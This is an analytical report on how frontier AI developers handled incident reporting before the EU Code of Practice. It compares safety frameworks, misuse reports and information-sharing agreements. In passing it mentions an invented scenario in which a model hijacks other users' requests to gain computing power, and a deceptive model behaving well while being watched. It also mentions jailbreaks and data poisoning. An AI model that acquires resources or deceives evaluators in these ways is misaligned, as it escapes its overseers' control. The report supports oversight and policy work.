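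In the first stage, *preparation*, the developer works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe and sets a threshold for acting. For biological weapons, one threshold might be clear evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Crossing it would lead to an emergency meeting, and everyone except safety-critical customers would be moved back to an older model. A written plan sets out who is on the response team and who may make which decisions. Software should make some decisions without human approval, because a person would be too slow. The researchers cite Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. Customers who depend on the model need an agreed fallback, such as a simpler system or human staff.

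*Monitoring and analysis* means looking for possible incidents through repeated tests of the released model, automatic checks on its inputs and outputs, user complaints, news stories, and incident databases. O'Brien and colleagues call the last three "incident reporting", although they mean tracking. The Code later listed much the same sources for companies to check. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless events such as authorised security tests, and false alarms. Serious cases go from an analyst to the head of the security team, then to the company's chief information security officer.

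In the *execution* stage, the developer immediately alerts the relevant government agencies and, where useful, other developers. It judges how severe the incident is and then tries to contain it. That may only take closing one account. If the user has already passed the pathogen design to others, it is too late to contain the original incident, but the developer can still stop other people from doing the same thing. A lasting repair may need changes to the model and a lot of testing. The researchers list five kinds of correction:

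- block particular users, or admit only approved ones;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- remove or filter capabilities;
- forbid certain uses;
- shut the model down.

*Recovery and follow-up* begins when the immediate danger is over. The developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring the service. It informs customers, starting with those whose own users could be hurt. Then it reviews the root cause and why its earlier risk assessment missed the problem.

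One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how quickly a developer is supposed to respond. Shortly after 1 a.m., a model with internet access starts hijacking other people's requests to get more computing power. Customers mark its strange answers as unsatisfactory, and when more than 3% of responses are marked this way, an automatic rule cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there has been a hack. The chief executive and the security chief are asleep, so the team leader follows the plan, shuts the model down and alerts contacts in government. In the real ChatGPT data leak of March 2023, a user gave the first warning.

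The paper proposes a design that its authors did not test in a company, but they cited Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying that preparation had reduced red tape when the company repaired the Bing chatbot. They also expected companies to have some of the tools, since OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy and withdrawn an unreliable product. They did not know whether such tools would be enough in a catastrophe.

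They acknowledged that too many false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts, and that a shutdown can break customers' products and send them to a competitor, so a cautious company may lose out to a reckless one. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, but few businesses had come to rely on either. The proposal also set no specific deadline beyond "immediately" and left each developer to decide which agency to call, gaps that the Code later filled.

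### Why the frameworks concentrated on tests before release

The companies focused on preventing incidents mainly because the harms they had in mind were so large. Anthropic's policy addressed catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It makes little sense to wait for harm on that scale and then learn from it. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this and wrote that good safety engineering tries to remove hazards before it has to respond to accidents. Theft was another reason, because a model that would be dangerous if stolen needs strong security as soon as it exists, which may be long before release.

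Capability tests also suited public promises, because a company can say in advance when it will run a test and what it will do if the model passes. The schedules below use "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods.

| Framework | When the company tests | When it tells outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Other laboratories and, in the worst misuse cases, authorities; both only from ASL-3 |
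| OpenAI, beta (December 2023) | As often as needed, including after any increase of more than twofold | No set notice to an authority |
| Google DeepMind, first version (May 2024) | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of further fine-tuning | Undecided |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Routine checks, with a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements | The US government, if a model needs more than ASL-2 |

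Tests can miss dangers for several reasons. O'Brien and colleagues expected early tests to be crude. They also thought that some dangers would appear only when a model encountered other systems or determined criminals, that a deceptive model might behave well while being watched, and that some harms would take time to develop. Users can also make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools. The follow-up paper *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the warning and adds that corrections depend on continuous logging and monitoring. The companies had accepted some of this, which is why Anthropic retested its models at intervals. But retests can detect only new capabilities, not whether anyone has been hurt.

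Most harm also falls far below the level of a catastrophe. The Code requires a report after a single death, while Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy for risks of thousands of deaths. Incidents often didn't involve dangerous capabilities either. The Bing chatbot's outbursts required no dangerous skill, and Microsoft would have learned nothing about them by testing whether the chatbot could help make bioweapons.

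The companies never claimed that their frameworks covered everything. Anthropic left misinformation, bias and customer privacy to other work, and OpenAI called its framework "just one piece" of its approach to safety. This was a sensible division of labour, but Anthropic published its thresholds for catastrophic risk in detail and mentioned its existing "misuse escalation procedures" only as a phrase in a table. At the end of 2024, the frameworks specified how much extra computing power would trigger a new round of tests, but not who at the company would hear about a user's death, or whether any government would.

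## What the safety frameworks in force in July 2025 said about incidents

By March 2025, twelve AI developers had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI revised theirs that spring. The table shows the version each company had in force in July 2025, when the experts delivered the Code, and the severe risks that version covered.

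| Developer | Version in July 2025 | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0, 4 February 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; accelerated AI research; models that undermine human control |
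| Microsoft | 1, February 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Public by March 2025 | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| xAI | Draft, 20 February 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control |
| Meta | Public by March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons |
| NVIDIA | Public by March 2025 | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |
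| Cohere | February 2025 | Malware; child sexual exploitation; discriminatory outputs; insecure code |
| G42 | Public by March 2025 | Biological threats; cyberattacks |
| Naver | Public by March 2025 | Loss of control; misuse, such as for biochemical weapons |
| Magic | Public by March 2025 | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; self-replication; biological weapons |

Google DeepMind did not replace version 2.0 of its framework until 22 September 2025, according to its *Frontier Safety* page. In its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), xAI said it expected the draft to apply only to future models that it was not yet developing, and it promised an update within three months. The next known version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the draft. So in July xAI's published framework was apparently still the draft, which was not written for the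 models xAI was already selling.

The right-hand column shows that most of these companies were planning for weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control, whereas a serious incident under the AI Act can be a single death or serious illness. Cohere and NVIDIA came closer to the Act's fundamental-rights category by including discrimination, and METR notes that both emphasised risks in particular fields of use.

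### Why METR's comparison can't settle the question

METR found nine elements that recur across the frameworks, and incident reporting is not one of them. The nine are capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on release, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, thorough testing of what a model can do, a schedule for tests, accountability, and a process for updates.

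METR's method doesn't support the conclusion that the frameworks had nothing on incidents. METR drew up its nine elements in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in 2025 it checked whether nine newer frameworks had them too. A rule on incidents that appeared only in a newer framework would not have been included. Microsoft, for example, promises channels for reporting "serious incidents", which none of METR's elements captures. METR kept the same nine elements in its December 2025 edition, although it printed extracts from the Code beside them.

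METR's comparison therefore does not show what Amazon, xAI, Meta, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic had written about incidents. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, for instance, starts from capability thresholds, as the others do, but could still include a paragraph on incidents. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft allow firmer answers.

### Eight questions for four frameworks

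The questions in this table follow an incident from discovery to the archive, and the Code has an answer to nearly all of them.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an incident defined? | No, but there are three example scenarios | No | No | No, though the phrase "serious incidents" appears |
| Does it cover model behaviour, or only security? | Security, plus severe jailbreaks and vulnerabilities in released models | "Incident" refers only to security; separate rules deal with failing safeguards | Misuse and attempted misuse | Model performance, including serious incidents |
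| Which sources does the company watch? | User reports, automatic misuse detection, rewards for finding jailbreaks | Examples include user requests, model responses, usage patterns and user reports | Misuse cases, later tests, monitoring statistics | Abuse monitoring; reports from staff, customers and outsiders |
| What does it record? | Action taken after breaches of the policy; "any necessary" logs | Reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions | Nothing specified for incidents | Nothing specified for incidents |
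| Who hears inside the company? | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the board, for breaches of the policy | On-call staff, for security; the Safety Advisory Group and leadership, for urgent severe risks | Company councils, when a test result crosses an alert threshold | Not specified for incidents |
| Does an incident trigger notice to a government? | No | No | No | No |
| Is there a deadline? | No | No | No | No |
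| How long does the company keep incident records? | No period | No period | No period | No period |

All four companies left out the items in the last three rows, which are the parts of incident reporting an outsider could most easily check. The companies differ more on the other rows than METR's summary suggests.

### Anthropic's three incident scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, repeats the promise from version 2.0 to write procedures for incident scenarios and run exercises (section 7.1). The three example scenarios are still a pause in training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak or vulnerability.

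Developers have published the most detail about pausing training. While a new model is in training, Anthropic compares it with the model that first needed the stronger security standard, ASL-3. If the new model is at least as capable, Anthropic stops training until that standard is in place, and it warns its staff beforehand that such pauses can happen. The procedure is clear, but an internal measurement triggers it. Nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the Code wouldn't treat it as a serious incident.

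A theft of weights would fall under the Code's five-day limit. Anthropic lists defences such as log management and traps for intruders, but it doesn't publish who would lead the response to a theft or whom the company would call. This omission matters a little more in version 2.2 than before, because Anthropic stopped promising that its ASL-3 security would stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

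Anthropic's promised procedures for severe jailbreaks include restricting access to a model in emergencies that the company can't otherwise contain. The policy describes similar steps for a model whose safeguards aren't ready in time. Anthropic could block certain responses, switch to a weaker model for one subject, or make its automatic monitoring more sensitive. If several options are safe enough, it will choose the one that changes least for customers. If none is, it will replace the model with a less capable one. These steps are much like the corrections O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

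None of the three scenarios involves a model harming a user without an attack. Users can report harmful or dangerous output inside the product, but Anthropic doesn't describe what happens to those reports.

The wording also makes the promise hard to check. In May 2025, seven months after version 2.0, Anthropic still wrote that it "will develop" the procedures. That sentence may have been left unedited after the work was finished, so it doesn't show that the procedures were missing. But the policy has no date for finishing them, no frequency for the exercises and no commitment to publish the results. Anthropic planned to pay an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it had kept its main procedural commitments, but it had not settled which commitments to check.

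Noncompliance reports, which staff could already make anonymously under version 2.0, have a much fuller procedure. Anthropic promises to protect staff who make these reports from retaliation, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's own conduct can go to a board member. The officer must promptly tell the board about breaches that pose a material risk, while minor ones can wait for a quarterly summary. Anthropic published who should hear about breaches of its own policy and how soon, but left the equivalent rules for harm to other people to its internal procedures.

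### How quickly Anthropic must close a jailbreak

Section 4.1 of the policy sets out what Anthropic must show before it releases a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards. When version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the company still held all its models to the lower ASL-2 standard. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections eight days later, so these requirements applied to a model on the market by July.

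One requirement is "rapid remediation", which means Anthropic must show that it will find and fix any compromise of the released system, such as a jailbreak, quickly enough that the system as a whole doesn't meaningfully help an adversary cause a catastrophe. How quickly depends on what attackers could do in the meantime. Anthropic's weapons threshold is based on what people with a basic scientific education could achieve with a model's help in up to a year. By that measure, a jailbreak might matter very little if it is fixed within a day but a lot if it stays open for several months. A company could reasonably spend less time on a compromise that doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

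This kind of standard adapts well to new threats but is difficult for an outsider to apply, because the answer depends on Anthropic's own estimate of what an attacker could do.

Anthropic suggests several ways to meet the requirement, such as fixing weaknesses quickly, being able to involve the police, and keeping the logs needed for this work. The policy names no event that would require Anthropic to call the police. Version 1.0 specified keeping logs for at least 30 days at ASL-3, but version 2.2 gives no minimum period. Anthropic explained in its October 2024 change log that it was making its safeguard requirements less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. Without a minimum period, anyone investigating an incident later can't tell from the policy whether the logs should still exist.

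Under a related monitoring requirement, Anthropic must decide in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and it must review the system's performance at reasonable intervals. Examples include jailbreak bounties and analysis of past use. This is a form of tracking, and it is better designed than a general promise to watch for problems because the company must commit to a test before it knows the results.

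Anthropic records its case for meeting these requirements in a Safeguards Report, which goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision and then to the board. The company publishes a summary when it releases the model and reapproves the safeguards at least once a year. So the public can learn how Anthropic plans to handle jailbreaks, but the policy doesn't provide for a public account of each one.

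### OpenAI's on-call staff and urgent route

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers lesser harms. The framework mentions incidents in an appendix on security controls, which says that on-call staff will monitor security and event logs around the clock to detect, sort and respond to security incidents.

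OpenAI's promise to have staff on call is the most concrete operational promise in the four frameworks, but it is narrow in two ways. First, OpenAI lists it among the practices it will require for models with "High" capability, and in April 2025 it wrote that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It may well have had staff on call anyway. Second, the staff would be reading logs of access to computers, so they would have a good chance of noticing an intruder like the one who entered OpenAI's forum in 2023, but very little chance of noticing that a chatbot was giving a distressed person dangerous advice.

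Other parts of OpenAI's framework deal with model behaviour without using the word "incident". If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, which is close to the first steps of an incident response. The framework's example safeguards include automatic monitors for harmful requests, human investigators, closer contact with law enforcement, and permanent user bans. It also suggests measuring how quickly monitoring teams detect and act on violations and how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, but sets no target for either.

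For AI agents, which can take actions on a computer without a person approving each step, OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes logging every action in a database that nobody can edit and having automatic monitors check the log for harm. Such a log would address the Code drafters' worry that evidence could be lost or overwritten before anyone investigates. But OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and doesn't commit to any item on it.

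Version 2 keeps the beta version's urgent route to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair should still coordinate an immediate response with the company's leadership. The group can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

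OpenAI's process would suit the discovery that a released model can help a novice make a pathogen. A single death would normally fall far below the threshold, since "severe harm" means thousands of casualties. The process stays within OpenAI even if the risk leads to a catastrophe.

OpenAI also promises to track and investigate possible breaches of the framework and to take proportionate corrective action. Any employee can report a possible breach under its Raising Concerns Policy. This is like Anthropic's noncompliance process but has fewer stages. The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to telling the board about such cases or publishing anything about them.

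### The drills OpenAI gave up

The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework recommended at least one safety drill a year. In the change log of version 2, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" because it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming and assessing its safeguards.

This argument has some merit. An annual exercise covers one scenario on one day, while a company that releases new models every few months needs to test its safeguards all the time. Continuous testing would probably find more weaknesses.

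Red-teaming can reveal that a filter fails, but it doesn't normally test, as drills do, whether the person on duty at night knows whom to wake and has the authority to withdraw a product, or whether managers will hesitate because a large customer depends on it. OpenAI had itself given the last of these as a reason for drills in 2023, and nothing in its new approach replaces that test. Anthropic kept its commitment to exercises, so by July 2025 the two companies differed on a point where they had once been close. OpenAI may have continued some drills without announcing them, since "deprioritize" doesn't mean "abolish".

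Version 2 also dropped the monthly report to the board that the beta version had promised. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports from the leadership, but this power helps only if the directors know there is something to ask about.

Version 2 also removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse, and would keep studying how its models relate to users, including the effects on emotional well-being. It said these risks didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The change was consistent with that definition, but it placed the effects of chatbots on users' mental health outside the only document in which OpenAI had published a process for raising urgent matters with its leadership.

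### Google DeepMind's reviews and Microsoft's reporting channels

In version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind says it should periodically review whether its safeguards still work, drawing on incidents of misuse and attempted misuse, further tests, new analysis of threats, and statistics about its "intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes".

Google DeepMind planned to collect statistics on misuse escalations, so it had, or expected to have, some way of escalating misuse. The framework doesn't describe that process. Its notification list covers test results. When a model crosses an alert threshold, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Including attempted misuse in a review is sensible because a blocked attempt can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. The Code later used near misses for a similar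 purpose.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is the only one of the four that uses the words "serious incidents". As part of monitoring released models, Microsoft provides channels for employees, customers and outsiders to raise concerns about how a model performs, including incidents that threaten the public or national security. It then applies fixes as appropriate and changes its customer documentation where necessary.

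The wording is unusually broad. It covers performance as well as security, and it invites reports from people who are neither Microsoft employees nor customers. On a generous reading, it would have covered the complaints about the Bing chatbot that testers in India posted in 2022. Those testers had found a place to complain, but it was unclear whether anyone with authority read what they wrote. The framework doesn't ensure that someone would. It names no recipient for reports, sets no time limit, and doesn't define what separates a serious incident from an ordinary complaint.

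Microsoft does specify that employees can raise concerns about the framework itself through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they like and with protection from retaliation. In three of the four frameworks, the clearest protection goes to employees who report that the company has broken or misapplied its own rules or governed AI badly, while customers with evidence that a model has hurt somebody get at most a reporting form.

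### Telling a government about a capability

Two of the companies addressed sharing information with governments. Anthropic repeated its promise to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share information with appropriate authorities if a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety.

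These promises have a different trigger from incident reporting. Anthropic's applies when tests can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so it applied to Claude Opus 4 because of an assessment, whether or not the model had hurt anyone. An incident report is made after something has happened. In the invented attack on a freight company, criminals used a model to write phishing emails and adapt code, which a model far below either company's thresholds might be able to do. The Code would have required the developer to report the attack within five days, but neither promise would have applied.

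The contents would differ too. Google DeepMind lists the model's characteristics that bear on the risk, the design and results of the company's evaluations, and its plans for reducing the danger. An official would learn what the model might do but nothing about a victim, a date or a sequence of events, because an incident would not necessarily have happened. The information would help a government prepare, but it would not help police find the people who had broken into the freight company.

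Google DeepMind's promise to inform governments is also heavily qualified. The company need not notify any government that a model has reached a critical capability level if it judges its safeguards adequate. Even when the risk is unmitigated, it only "aims" to share information, and only where this will facilitate the development of safe AI. Anthropic's promise is firmer, since the company says it "will" notify, but it names no agency or deadline. It also covers only the United States, so a European authority could learn of the same model later or from press reports.

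An incident could lead indirectly to one of these notices. Suppose Anthropic learned that someone had used a model for a task the company had thought the model couldn't perform. The Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment at any time, and if it showed that the model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic would have to notify the US government. The government would then learn that the model was more capable than expected, but the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to mention the person whose actions had led to the discovery.

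### Were the frameworks the wrong place to look?

The companies can fairly answer much of this criticism by saying that safety frameworks were never meant to hold incident procedures. The industry's own description supports this. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published in June, a month before the Code, describes frameworks as a way of using thresholds to decide when a model needs more tests or safeguards and when a developer should pause or restrict its work. The frameworks are meant to identify abilities that could enable extreme harm before that harm occurs. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which led many companies to write frameworks, asked for thresholds but not incident reports.

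The companies also pointed to other work, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2023. Google DeepMind calls its framework a complement to Google's existing practices, and Microsoft describes its own as part of a broader governance programme that covers all its AI models. There are also good reasons not to publish every emergency plan. For example, an attacker could benefit from knowing which alarms lead to an immediate shutdown.

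This defence is right that omissions from a framework prove little, and a count of missing clauses does not measure safety.

The argument that frameworks should deal only with extreme risks is less convincing for the catastrophes they do cover. OpenAI's framework starts by defining a harm that would include an attack that killed thousands of people, but it contains no commitment to tell a government if safeguards failed and somebody used its model in such an attack. Anthropic's framework is hardly better, with law enforcement as one example of an escalation. A company can limit its framework to extreme risks and still say what it will do if one of them materialises.

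The companies were also inconsistent about leaving incidents out of their frameworks. Anthropic put exercises and incident scenarios in its policy, OpenAI included on-call staff and an urgent route to its leadership, and Microsoft invited reports of serious incidents. But the companies mostly did not commit to telling anyone outside about an incident. Confidentiality can't fully explain this, because a company can promise to inform an authority within five days without revealing how it detects incidents.

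Whatever the companies were doing internally, a user, a regulator or a victim's family couldn't have learned from the four frameworks whom a company would tell about a serious incident, or when. The most likely explanation is that no rule in July 2025 required these companies to report such incidents, and few companies volunteer a deadline they might miss.

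## Misuse reports, information sharing and questionnaire answers, 2024 to 2025

Developers disclosed some incidents outside their safety frameworks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accounts of people misusing their models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn one another about certain dangers. Several companies also answered an OECD questionnaire about how they handle incidents.

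### OpenAI's misuse reports

OpenAI published its first misuse report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, on 14 February 2024. It covers five hacking groups with ties to governments: two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI identified and closed the groups' accounts, working with Microsoft's threat intelligence team.

The groups had mostly used the models for routine work. The Russian group read up on satellite communication and radar imaging. The North Korean group looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text it could use in phishing emails. One of the Chinese groups translated technical papers and researched common ways to hide a running process on a computer. OpenAI concluded that its models gave such groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could do without AI, which matched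 the results of earlier tests it had run with outside experts. OpenAI had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the tasks it listed support it. The company also promised to keep informing the public about such groups "when warranted", which left it to decide which cases to publish.

The reports then widened in scope. In May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered secret campaigns to sway public opinion, and OpenAI said its services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) followed in October, in a year when many countries held elections. By February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) included eight case studies, among them romance scams and an apparent attempt to build a surveillance tool.

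In its February 2025 report, OpenAI argued that AI companies can see activity that others can't. An email provider sees messages and a social network sees posts, but a chatbot company may see the same person debugging code, translating documents and drafting the posts. In one case, accounts possibly linked to North Korea asked for help with code that contained unknown web addresses for downloading programs. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security companies' products now detect those programs. This is better than only closing an account because it also protects people who have never used ChatGPT.

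After OpenAI shared its findings on a romance scam, Meta also told OpenAI that the activity appeared to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. Another tip from Meta led OpenAI to ban accounts that may have belonged to a different scam. No reporting law required the companies to share this information, and in these cases they did not wait for proof of serious harm.

### Google and Anthropic follow

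Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* on 29 January 2025, using research from throughout 2024. According to TechTarget, Google found government-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries misusing its Gemini chatbot, but none had successfully used it to find new techniques or vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025) lists the main uses as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and content writing.

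Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, later summarised Google's January report as showing that attackers used Gemini mostly for productivity gains. But in November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use new kinds of AI-enabled malware in active operations. A developer that publishes its findings once a year may therefore leave the public with outdated information.

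Anthropic's first major misuse report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), is dated March but was published on 23 April. It has four case studies. In one, a person used Claude to improve tools for collecting leaked passwords to security cameras. In another, the operators of a recruitment scam had Claude polish their messages to job seekers in Eastern Europe. In a third, a beginner used Claude to build malware that would normally have required more skill. Anthropic said it had not confirmed any successful real-world use in these three cases.

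The fourth case was a commercial service that ran over 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. The service used Claude to write the accounts' posts and to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore posts by real users. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the messages looked like those of a state-affiliated campaign but had not confirmed a link to any government.

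Anthropic also explained how it found these people. Automatic filters called classifiers check what users ask and what Claude answers. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations so investigators can look for patterns. Anthropic described the investigators' work as a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection misses. This is one of the fuller public descriptions of tracking from before the Code, but it covers only deliberate misuse.

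Misuse reports do not show how common misuse is. Anthropic said it picked its examples because they illustrated new trends, and OpenAI published cases when it saw fit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no misuse reports from xAI and none from Meta about its frontier models, though Meta issued quarterly reports about its social platforms.

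The reports also cover different events from the Code. Three of Anthropic's four cases had no confirmed victim, so under the Code they would probably have been near misses at most. By publishing them, Anthropic went further than the Code would have required. But misuse reports cover cases where someone misused the model, so they would not normally include a person who became ill after following a chatbot's advice.

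### A job fraud and the Code's nine items

OpenAI's longer case studies from February 2025 have four headings: actor, behaviour, "completions" (what the model wrote) and impact. One case study describes fake applicants who tried to get jobs at Western companies. Microsoft and Google had linked similar schemes to North Korea, which reportedly uses the wages to fund the state, but OpenAI could not determine where the people behind the accounts were. The table compares this case study with the nine items that the Code requires in a final report.

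| Item in the Code | What OpenAI published | Supplied? |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | None | No |
| Harm and victims | Some applicants appeared to get jobs; no employers or losses named | Partly |
| Chain of events | Tailored CVs, invented referees, help in interviews, work done with the model, excuses for avoiding video calls | Yes |
| Model involved | "Our models", with no name or version | No |
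| Material showing the model's involvement | Descriptions of the text it produced and one sample post | Partly |
| Company's response | Dozens of accounts banned; insights shared with other companies and "relevant authorities" | Yes |
| Recommendations to authorities | None | No |
| Root cause analysis | The model's outputs, but not the prompts or any failure of safeguards | Partly |
| Related patterns | Similarity to the schemes described by Microsoft and Google; no data on near misses | Partly |

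The table covers only what OpenAI told the public. OpenAI may have recorded the dates and the model internally, and it may have told the authorities more. It had no obligation to publish any of this, and a detailed account of how the fraudsters got round its checks could have helped others copy them.

The missing root cause is harder to interpret. A fraudster's request for a cover letter looks much like an honest applicant's, so perhaps no safeguard failed and the model worked as designed. If so, OpenAI could have explained this in one sentence. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether OpenAI could have caught the scheme earlier.

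It is also unclear whether this fraud would count as a serious incident. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, but OpenAI wrote that it saw only a small part of the activity and would need information from others to assess the impact. The employers knew what they had paid but probably not that a chatbot had written the application. A developer can know a lot about how its model was involved and still not know whether the harm was serious enough to report.

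### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections, partly because competitors who exchange information can break competition law. The Forum had already arranged some briefings on published work, including OpenAI's misuse reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described.

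The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**, such as jailbreaks or "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful material in the data that a model learns from.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting without human control.

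These categories leave out many incidents. The fake job applicants used ordinary accounts for ordinary writing tasks, so their fraud doesn't obviously fit any category, although OpenAI could and did tell other companies about it separately. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice would fit even less well. The Forum says a narrow scope brings together teams working on the same problem and keeps participants willing to contribute.

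Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving defences, creating training data to close a known safety gap, and adding countermeasures to an incident response plan. The agreement limited sharing to members, so it gave governments, customers and outside researchers no right to the information.

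About a year later, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about subjects such as biology that could come from either a student or an attacker. The Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it didn't give the number of exchanges or an example of a flaw that a company had fixed because of a warning. The exchanges were plausibly useful, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. The good reasons for keeping jailbreaks secret apply much less strongly to a count of exchanges.

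The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It warns in the brief that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. The concern is reasonable, but the separation is hard to reconcile with the Code, under which the deadline starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, however it finds out. If a warning from Microsoft led Anthropic to discover that Claude had contributed to a death, Anthropic would presumably have ten days to report it. Exempting shared information would encourage companies to be open with each other, but it could also leave the AI Office unaware of a death that the companies knew about.

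### How outsiders could report a flaw

A flaw report describes a weakness in a model or product, whether or not it has harmed anyone. It is often the earliest warning a developer can get. In April 2025, OpenAI listed three routes for such reports in its answers to the OECD, published as its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

The first route was a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers tell a company about a weakness privately and give it time to respond before they publish. The second was a form for reporting unexpected or unwanted behaviour by a model. The third was a "bug bounty", run on the platform Bugcrowd, that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. OpenAI said it permitted and encouraged responsible red-teaming by good-faith security researchers through the bounty.

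OpenAI mentioned the form separately from the bounty. A researcher who broke into an OpenAI server could report it through an established process and perhaps be paid, while a user who noticed the chatbot encouraging someone's delusions could fill in the form. OpenAI didn't say in its answers whether the bounty also paid for reports of harmful output, how soon anyone would read the form, or when a complaint would become an incident with someone in charge of it.

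Anthropic answered the same questions by pointing to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its website about its safety commitments. Its safety framework mentioned user reports and rewards for finding jailbreaks, so it too had ways to receive both kinds of information. Companies that already had reporting forms and disclosure policies were well placed to meet the Code's requirement that they tell outsiders about reporting channels. They would still have to connect those channels to the people who decide whether an event is a serious incident.

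### What the companies told the OECD

The OECD's questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, is based on the G7's 2023 code of conduct. It includes a yes-or-no question on whether a company uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks. Other questions cover whether the company documents its response to reported incidents and whether it tells others about the incidents.

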